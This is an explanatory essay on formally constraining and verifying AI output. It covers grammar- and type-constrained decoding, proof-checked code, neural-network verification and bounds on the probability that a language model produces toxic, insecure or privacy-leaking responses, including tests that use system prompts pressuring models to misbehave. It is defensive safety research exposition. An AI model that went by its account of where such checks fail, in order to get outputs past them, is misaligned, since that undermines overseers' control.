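Suppose a model must write an expression in the small language of x, 1, + and ×, and has written `(x` so far. For the next token, it gives `)` a probability of 0.5, `+` and `+1` 0.2 each, and `hello` 0.1. Brackets in this language always contain an operator, so the software masks `)` as well as `hello`. The two remaining tokens then have a probability of 0.5 each.

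The token `+1` covers two of the grammar's symbols, and a single symbol can also span several tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `(bvand s t)`, an expression in a language for operations on bits. If a model writes the start of it as the tokens `(`, `b` and `v`, the parser has no complete symbol after the bracket, so it can't advance. The lexer, which groups characters into symbols, keeps a list of the operators that still fit (`bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`), so it allows `a`, `l` or `o` next but not `x`.

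A cruder system might accept only tokens that match exactly one symbol. It would mask `+1` and make the model write `+` and `1` separately, even if the model would normally write them as one token. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can make answers significantly less accurate.

The work of finding the permitted tokens depends on the grammar. A regular grammar describes strings that a finite automaton can recognise, such as dates in the form 2026-12-05, so the software can list the permitted tokens for each state in advance. A context-free grammar lets structures nest to any depth, as brackets do, so the parser needs a stack to track what is still open. For example, it can allow the token `))` only when at least two brackets are open.

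Grammar-constrained decoding works with any autoregressive model and any decoding rule, but it needs the model's full next-token distribution. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that OpenAI's service didn't provide this at the time, so outside developers couldn't apply the method to its models.

### Constraining types

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of the compilation errors in its models' TypeScript programs broke the language's typing rules, which determine what kinds of value each operation accepts. The other 6% were syntax errors.

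In one example, `num` is a number and the program so far ends with `parseInt(num`. The grammar would allow the model to continue with `, 10)`, but the result wouldn't compile because `parseInt` needs a string. Continuing with `.toString()` works because it converts the number to a string. To find such continuations, the software searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that lead from one type to another. If it finds no path from the current type to the required one, it rejects the token.

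Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on two collections of short programming tasks:

| Tasks | Programs | Failed to compile, unconstrained | Failed to compile, with type constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3,816 | 292 (7.7%) | 94 (2.5%) |
| MBPP | 2,304 | 248 (10.8%) | 117 (5.1%) |

Perfectly enforcing the grammar alone would have left 259 and 233 failures. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, for example from 79.6% to 81.8% for the model Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval.

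Checking every token in the vocabulary against the typing rules was too slow, so the software drew a token first and checked only that one, drawing again if it failed. Even with the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. The median time per program still rose by an average of 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

### What masking guarantees

Generation starts from a text that has at least one valid continuation, and every accepted token leaves at least one. The end marker is accepted only when the text is complete, so any output that ends with the marker is valid.

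The model may never reach the marker. It can keep opening brackets, as in `(x+(x+(x`, until it hits the length limit. Each step is allowed, but the output isn't a complete expression. Software can prevent this by tracking the shortest valid ending and forcing it when space runs out, though an ending chosen for its length is unlikely to produce a good answer.

Cut-offs help to explain why some programs in the table still failed to compile. Mündler and colleagues stopped each attempt after 300 seconds and counted whatever the model had written by then. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) later tested the same constraints in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* and found that only 0.69% of the constrained outputs were invalid for reasons other than a time or token limit.

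### How masking distorts the probabilities

A natural goal for constrained decoding, stated formally in *AdapTrack* (2025), is to preserve the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs. If the model gives one valid output twice the probability of another, the constrained system should too. Masking one token at a time doesn't preserve these ratios.

Suppose a model writes strings of two letters, each a or b, and the grammar forbids only aa.

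| String | Model alone | Model restricted to valid strings | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| ab | 2% | 10% | 82% |
| ba | 12% | 60% | 12% |
| bb | 6% | 30% | 6% |

The model chooses *a* as the first letter 82% of the time. Masking allows this because *ab* is valid, then forces the second letter to be *b*. As a result, *ab*, the least likely valid string, becomes by far the most common. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) traces the problem to masking's commitment to a beginning even if nearly all its likely endings are invalid.

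The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then finish with a valid string. That chance is about 2.4% after a (2 out of 82) and 100% after b. The products are 0.02 and 0.18, which scale up to the correct 10% and 90%. For a real model, calculating these chances requires adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations, so *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact calculation generally impractical.

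Rejection sampling avoids the calculation. The software samples outputs from the model without restrictions and discards invalid ones until a valid one appears, which gives exactly the right probabilities. This takes an average of five tries in the example, but would take a million if only one output in a million were valid.

Other methods approximate the correction. ASAp, from 2024, samples repeatedly and adjusts the probabilities as it goes. Özgü and colleagues train a small model for each grammar on 1,000 unconstrained outputs, to predict from the state of the parser and lexer whether a text will end up valid. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, masking's output was four to five times as far from the target distribution as their method's, and ASAp's was about ten times as far. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times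 as long. *GrammarRL* trains the language model itself with the mask on and rewards complete outputs.

Masking still allows only the three valid strings, so the distortion doesn't weaken the confinement. But it does make tests of the unconstrained model an unreliable guide to how often the constrained model will produce a given program. If ab were a harmful program, those tests would find it in 2% of outputs, and adding the grammar would make it 41 times as common.

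### When constraints make answers worse

Biagiola and colleagues found that type constraints significantly reduced the share of programs that passed their tests in all but two of the combinations of model, task collection and temperature. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval at a low temperature, the share fell from 82.3% to 72.3%.

This seems to contradict Mündler and colleagues, but the two experiments applied the constraints differently. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and used constraints only to regenerate the failures. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the start. The difference matters because the type checker covers only part of TypeScript. It would have blocked 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote without constraints.

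One of the blocked programs counts palindromes by calling `isPalindrome`, a function it defines further down. The checker doesn't support such calls. With the constraint on, the model got as far as `is` and had to choose an existing function, so it wrote `isNaN`, which checks whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the forced choice made the model loop until it reached the limit.

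Biagiola and colleagues tested this explanation on TOML, a simple format for configuration files. With a checker that covered the whole format, constraints improved correctness by 2.5% for a large model and up to 54% for a small one. When they removed features from the checker, correctness fell by up to 97%. Constraints therefore seem most useful for weaker models and for languages simple enough to check completely.

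### Languages in which every program halts

A program with valid syntax and types can still loop forever or delete files. One remedy is to choose a language that can't express the unwanted behaviour. For example, if a language has no instructions for accessing files, its programs can't delete any, as long as the software running them has no bugs.

A total language is one in which every program halts on every input. A simple way to build one is to forbid functions that call themselves and to allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Each loop then repeats a body that halts a finite number of times, so the whole program halts. Python's `for` loops don't qualify as they stand, because this one never ends if the list has anything in it:

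```
for item in items:
    items.append(item)
```

More flexible total languages let a function call itself on a smaller part of its input, such as a list without its first item. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) normally require evidence of this kind that a function halts.

No total language can express every program that always halts. If we number its programs, an ordinary program can take any n, run program n on the input n and add 1 to the result. This program always halts, but no program in the language computes the same function, because its result differs from program n's on the input n. The loss is small in practice, since most everyday tasks need only loops with a known limit.

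Halting is also a weak guarantee by itself. A program with ten nested loops of 1,000 repetitions each will halt, but only after running its innermost instruction 10³⁰ times, so a time limit is still useful. We can also know that a program always halts without knowing whether it ever returns a forbidden answer, as the Goldbach example showed.

### Accepting only code with a proof

Developers can cover many more kinds of behaviour by requiring the model to prove that its program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Someone writes the specification, the model writes the program and the proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the pair. The checker acts as an output filter like the one Melo and colleagues proposed. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker only has to check the proof it is given. However, it also rejects correct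 programs for which the model finds no proof.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs for a proof checker. It doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-generated code with a checked proof to handwritten code.

Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 human-written open-source libraries. Smith (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

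The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to make it crash. Claude turned these tests into specifications, and Rocq checked the proofs, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee that, from each of 239 starting points, the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The project found a bug in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude also fixed bugs and proved the corrected versions.

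The guarantee covers single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It doesn't establish that the libraries give correct results, so a decoder that turned every picture upside down could satisfy it.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind aimed at a more demanding property in *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026). They used AI agents to prove that machine code from Signal, the encrypted messaging system, provides its main security guarantees, including that old messages stay secret even if someone later steals a device's keys. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs depend on some 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, which people have to trust.

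The work took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). When the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, the system proved both versions insecure. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

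### What a proof leaves to trust

A proof guarantees nothing about software outside its scope. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime. The proof didn't cover the runtime, which is the supporting software that runs compiled Lean programs.

Checkers can have bugs too. Lean has had some, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, but programmers have written versions of its core in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Verifiers that work without a written proof are harder to trust. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found new bugs in the eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler.

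A proof can also rest on unproved assumptions. Lean accepts any statement a programmer declares as an axiom, so a reader has to check which axioms a result uses. The Ethereum Foundation's review of one set of Lean proofs lists assumptions about memory and the contents of lookup tables.

The specification is the hardest part to check, because no proof can show that it matches what people want. For a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, someone might require the result to be at least a and at least b. The program `return abs(a) + abs(b)` meets both conditions, and a checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the result to equal a or b.

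Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. Help Net Security describes an experiment that supports their argument. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs by writing informal proofs that the code was correct. It found all 21 when they told it which rule each piece of code should obey, but only eight when it had to infer the rules from the code.

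### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends the idea from programs to AI systems that act in the world. It proposes three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm per year. Developers of systems above some level of risk or capability would have to supply this evidence, as the makers of other safety-critical systems do.

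The case for the proposal has grown stronger since 2024, because AI can now write proofs that once took far too much work to be practical. Making proofs easier to write does little for the proposal's other two parts. Researchers can model a processor closely because it follows published rules, but nobody has comparable rules for how people respond to an AI system's output. If the world model leaves out an important effect, a valid proof can certify a dangerous system as safe.

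Metz raises a similar concern in *Cyber Defence*, that designers of ordinary software can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. A rule against a coding assistant's programs deleting a user's files would still permit a program that overwrites every file with zeros. Someone who thinks of this can add a rule against it, and another against programs that encrypt the files and discard the key.

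Developers can specify the airspace a drone must not enter as a set of coordinates. The proposal looks most practical for narrow systems like this, where people can state the danger precisely and model the surroundings well. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody has yet written a specification that covers every kind of harm and still lets the assistant be useful.

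## Can it be proved that a trained network never, or rarely, gives a certain output?

Suppose a drone's controller is a small neural network that turns sensor readings into a steering command. The network uses no randomness, so each input has exactly one output. It is then a purely mathematical question whether any readings in a given set would cause it to steer the drone into forbidden airspace.

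Network verification is an attempt to answer such questions. A verifier takes a trained network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries either to prove that every permitted input gives an output that meets the condition, or to find an input that doesn't. There are far too many permitted inputs to run the network on each one, so verifiers take a whole range of inputs at once and compute an over-approximation of the outputs, which is a set that contains every output the network can give for that range and may contain others.

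### Bounding many inputs at once

Take the tiny network y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), where x can be any number from 0 to 2. The simplest method, interval propagation, works out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it:

1. relu(x) lies between 0 and 2.
2. x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so relu(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

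The true range of y is only 0 to 1, because y equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. The interval bounds are sound but loose. The lower bound of −1 combines relu(x) = 0, which needs x = 0, with relu(x − 1) = 1, which needs x = 2. This method therefore can't prove that y is never negative, even though that's true.

A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on x. Since x is never negative here, relu(x) is simply x. The graph of relu(x − 1) has a bend, so we enclose it between two straight lines. It never rises above x/2, the line that joins its two ends, and never falls below x − 1. This gives

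- y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0
- y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1

which is exactly the true range.

How tight the bound is depends on the choice of lines. The constant 0 is also a valid lower line for relu(x − 1), but it gives only y ≤ x, so the upper bound is 2. Leading verifiers adjust the slopes automatically to get the tightest bound. In a deep network, they substitute the lines backwards through the layers until the bounds on the output depend only on the input.

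### Splitting into cases

Straight lines don't always give the exact range. If x can be anything from −1 to 2, both graphs bend inside that interval, and the best lines give bounds of −1/3 and 4/3. The true range is still 0 to 1.

We can close this gap by splitting the problem into two cases. When x is below 0, both units output 0, so y is 0. When x is between 0 and 2, the earlier argument applies. This proves that y stays between 0 and 1.

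Every unit whose input can be either positive or negative may need such a split, and n such units give up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main limit on verifiers that treat each unit as an either-or choice. Verifiers therefore split only when they have to. Branch and bound, the approach behind the best current tools, computes bounds for each case, drops the case if the bounds prove the condition, and otherwise splits it again.

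Splitting more cleverly can't remove the difficulty for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. We can see why it is hard by turning a 3-SAT formula into a network. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the unit relu(c − a − b), which is 1 if a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 0 for the other seven. The network has two outputs:

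- The first is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units. For inputs of 0s and 1s, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- The second adds up relu(x) − 2 · relu(x − ½) over all the inputs x. This is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

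Many individual networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers wrote in two months with Claude, solved all 100.

### From aircraft advice to millions of weights

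The Reluplex paper also introduced a solver of that name, which could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools. The paper tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 units, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five possible pieces of advice. Checking ten safety properties, some on every network, gives 186 problems. These originally took from seconds to days each, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools solved all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

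The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. It proved all 194 properties in a collection of networks for computer systems, such as database indexes. The largest network in that collection has 37 million weights.

The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty. The database and video-streaming networks have at most 308 inputs, whereas an image classifier has thousands, all of which can vary. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained to be easy to verify, labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. Given 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the images are labelled correctly and keep the same label if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. It ran out of time on another 6.6%.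 On a set of 60 problems chosen to include many hard ones from classifiers like this, the best tool solved 38.

Transformers are even harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 weights and at most three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler component to make verification easier.

The competition's text problems involve verifying only a small network. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the network, which has about 4,000 weights, sorts the list into one of two classes, such as whether or not a user is asking if they're talking to a machine. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that the network gives the right class everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems,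 proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, because it can be any point in the box. A new rewording could also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

A successful proof supports a "never" claim for one set of weights and one set of inputs. For example, a proof about an image classifier covers tiny changes to one photograph and doesn't extend to other photographs. The claim also depends on the verifier being correct. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that the organisers marked as incorrect, in some cases because a counterexample was missing. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so an output very close to the limit could cross it.

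### Bounding the probability of a bad response

A language model with a fixed prompt needs a different method because there is no range of inputs to approximate. One forward pass gives the exact probability of every possible next token, and under greedy decoding, a single run shows what the model will write. Sampling is harder to analyze because it can produce an enormous number of different responses.

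If software samples from the full distribution, every text has a probability above zero, so we can't prove that the model never gives a particular output. However, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that puts guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability of a bad response. The verifier needs an oracle, which here means a program that reads a finished response and always gives the same verdict on it, pass or fail.

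BEAVER builds part of the tree of possible responses. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a text is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The ends of the branches explored so far form the frontier. It consists of finished responses that passed the oracle's check, finished responses that failed it, and open texts, which are either unfinished or finished but not yet checked. BEAVER repeatedly takes the most probable open text. If the text is finished, the oracle checks it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs one forward pass and adds all the possible next tokens to the tree.

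Let P be the probability that a response passes. At any moment,

- P is at least the total probability of the responses that passed
- P is at most 1 minus the total probability of the responses that failed

The gap between these bounds is the total probability of the open texts, because each of them might still lead to either verdict.

Suppose a coding assistant gets a request for a command that lists files, and the oracle fails any response that contains `rm`, the command for deleting files. Here are the first three forward passes for a toy model:

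| Pass | Text expanded | New texts and their probabilities | Bounds on P after judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | `ls` 0.70, `rm` 0.20, `echo` 0.10 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | `ls` | `ls` + end 0.56, `ls -a` 0.14 | 0.56 to 1 |
| 3 | `rm` | `rm` + end 0.18, `rm -r` 0.02 | 0.56 to 0.82 |

After the second pass, the most probable open text is the finished response `ls`, which passes, so the lower bound rises to 0.56. After the third, the finished response `rm` fails, so the upper bound falls to 0.82. The open texts are now `ls -a`, `echo` and `rm -r`. Their total probability, 0.14 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.26, is the gap between the bounds. We already know that this model gives a forbidden response between 18% and 44% of the time.

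BEAVER can save work when later tokens can't undo a failure. Every response that starts with `rm` contains `rm`, so the oracle could reject the whole branch after the first pass. This would lower the upper bound to 0.80 without the third pass.

### How much work does this take?

BEAVER stops when no open text has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. If responses have at most L tokens, this takes at most L/ε forward passes. At most 1/ε texts of a given length can have a probability above ε, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. An unfinished text has between 0 and L − 1 tokens, so there are L possible lengths. At most L/ε unfinished texts therefore exceed ε, and BEAVER expands each of them once, using one forward pass.

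Wadhwa and colleagues prove that taking the most probable text first expands exactly these texts. Any other method that expands one text per forward pass would also have to expand all of them to reach the same tolerance, so it could not use fewer passes.

For L = 32 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 32,000 passes. The paper's test on toxic language used these values, and the average for four of the five models was between about 450 and 600 passes.

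A small tolerance can still leave a large gap, because the probabilities of many unlikely open texts can add up to a large total. In the paper's worked example, a tolerance of 0.08 leaves a gap of 0.33.

A real vocabulary can have about 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER also drops the least likely branches to save memory. It adds their probability to the upper bound, as if they all passed, which keeps the bounds sound.

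### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights on three kinds of failure. They used 300 prompts for each kind, which combined ordinary test requests with system prompts that pressure the model to misbehave.

- **Leaked email addresses.** A response of up to 16 tokens fails if it contains one of 3,294 addresses from a public collection of emails.
- **Insecure code.** A completion of up to 32 tokens fails if it matches a list of known insecure patterns.
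- **Toxic language.** A response of up to 32 tokens fails if a trained classifier gives it, or any beginning of it, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that more than 10% of responses fail, safe if it proves that at most 10% do, and undecided otherwise. "Safe" is a weak guarantee, because if a million users sent such a prompt, up to 100,000 of them could get a bad response.

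On toxicity, BEAVER certified 969 of the 1,500 combinations of model and prompt as risky and 218 as safe. Gemma-3-12B had 281 risky prompts and Qwen3-4B only 54. But Qwen3-4B was risky on 103 of the insecure-code prompts, nearly as many as Gemma-3-12B's 117, so a good result on one kind of failure is weak evidence of a good result on another.

The paper compares BEAVER with a sampling verifier, which draws whole responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. The sampling verifier's bounds are also certain, but repeated responses don't tighten them and new ones may tighten them very little. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. On email addresses, the two methods reached similar verdicts, but sampling took 13 times as many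 passes.

Despite the figure of 7.6, ordinary testing would usually catch these prompts with a few dozen samples, because on average more than three quarters of Llama-3.3-70B's probability went to responses that BEAVER had proved toxic. The sampling verifier's budget of 2,500 passes is enough for at least 78 responses of 32 tokens. If the true rate of toxic responses were 10% or less, the chance that at least half of those 78 would be toxic is below one in 10¹⁷. BEAVER provides certainty instead of very high statistical confidence, and gives the same answer every time.

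The bounds can also support claims about untested prompts. The 300 prompts are a random sample of a much larger set of combinations, so the share that BEAVER certifies as risky gives a statistical estimate for the whole set. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the combinations in the email test are risky for every one of the five models.

### Short answers, open weights and imperfect oracles

The main limit on BEAVER is the length of the response. If a model has an effective choice of 1.2 tokens at each step, the probability of a typical text falls below one in a thousand after 38 tokens. With a tolerance ε of 0.001, BEAVER would leave nearly all longer responses open. Dividing ε by 1,000 gains only another 38 tokens and may take up to a thousand times as many passes per token of length.

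For the same reason, BEAVER is poorly suited to proving that failures are very rare. To prove that a model fails less than once in a million responses, BEAVER would have to bring the total probability of all open texts below one in a million. This is practical only if a small number of responses have nearly all the probability.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to two such models by sampling chains and computing bounds only for the short answer after each. In the test for insecure code, they looked at chains whose draft code passed the security check. For 22% of one model's chains and 49% of the other's, BEAVER proved that the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of failing that check, which someone reading only the chain would have missed.

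BEAVER also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, so it can be used on open models and by developers checking their own models, but not by outsiders who receive only text. The results apply to sampling from the unmodified distribution (temperature 1), so a product with another temperature or top-p setting needs a new calculation. They also don't cover anything the model would write after the 32nd token.

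The oracle can be wrong as well. A toxicity classifier may misjudge sarcasm, and a list of insecure patterns can't contain every security flaw. A "risky" verdict therefore supports the claim that this model, with this prompt and these settings, fails this check more than 10% of the time, but it doesn't show that the failed responses are harmful.

### Proving only that harm is possible

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree, but only for harmful responses. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, and this bound can only rise as the search continues.

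To find these branches quickly, the method averages the model's internal vectors over 64 harmful example responses to the prompt and over 64 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction that tends to go with harmful text. The search prioritizes probable branches whose vectors point in this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still true.

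In one experiment, a model with 3 billion weights received a dangerous request, and a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful response, so by the standard statistical formula, the probability of harm was between zero and about 5%. With the same budget, the guided search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. In other experiments the lower bound was as small as 10⁻³⁴. Such a bound shows that a harmful response is possible, but it has no practical meaning for ordinary use.

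A lower bound like this can refute the claim that a model is safe but can't support it, because a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷, for example, is compatible with a true probability of 4%. Wadhwa and colleagues report that their own implementation of the method certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did. However, that test used the 10% threshold, and the guided search is more useful for finding harmful responses that sampling would almost never produce.

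### Estimates without a guarantee

When proven bounds are too loose or take too much computation, researchers can still estimate a small probability. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) called this problem low-probability estimation. The task was to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model choose a particular token. They used greedy decoding, so only the prompts were random.

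They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal digits. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) prompts to get close to the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, in which plain sampling would usually miss any given one of these tokens.

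One approach, importance sampling, draws prompts from a different distribution that favours the rare output, then weights each hit by the prompt's original probability divided by its new one. Suppose a single prompt triggers the output and normally comes up once in a million draws. If the new distribution gives that prompt half the time, each hit counts as 10⁻⁶ ÷ ½ = 2 × 10⁻⁶. Half the draws are hits, so the average over all draws is 10⁻⁶, the correct probability. But the method still has to find triggering prompts, and it returns an estimate of zero if it finds none.

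Another approach extrapolates from the network's internal vectors without searching for a prompt that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton split the vector from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combined each first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and they counted how many would produce the token. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

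Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still considered extrapolation promising, because it might work when nobody can find a prompt that triggers the output. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability, which might reduce failures that a search for bad prompts would miss.

Which estimator is best depends on how we score errors. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero scores infinity, so they had to adjust the estimates before scoring them. The adjustment used the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

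In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu proposed a family of scores that stay finite when an estimate is zero and let the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate. They also tested a new estimator that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with many internal vectors and keeps those that come closest to producing the token. It copies them with slight changes, then repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage.

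On the same small models, the new method beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation for one and four layers, and roughly tied with it for two, when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates much more, the extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer it for that reason. But it doesn't give an upper bound, and either method's estimate can be far too low for a particular token. The new method's vectors come from a distribution fitted to real ones, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

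Parulekar and Liu also describe a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) for estimating the chance of a harmful response to a fixed prompt, the same problem BEAVER addresses. The method alters a model's internal vectors to make harmful responses common, samples from the altered model, and corrects the estimate for the alteration. This takes far fewer samples than testing the original model, but it gives an estimate instead of a guaranteed bound.

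An estimate of this kind supports a claim such as "our best guess is one in a hundred million, from a method that was usually within a certain factor on cases we could check". Checking was possible only because the models were tiny and the events were not too rare. Even on these models, checking an estimate of 10⁻¹⁵ by brute force would take more than 10¹⁵ runs, so anyone who relies on such an estimate has to assume that the method stays accurate for events much rarer than those in the tests.
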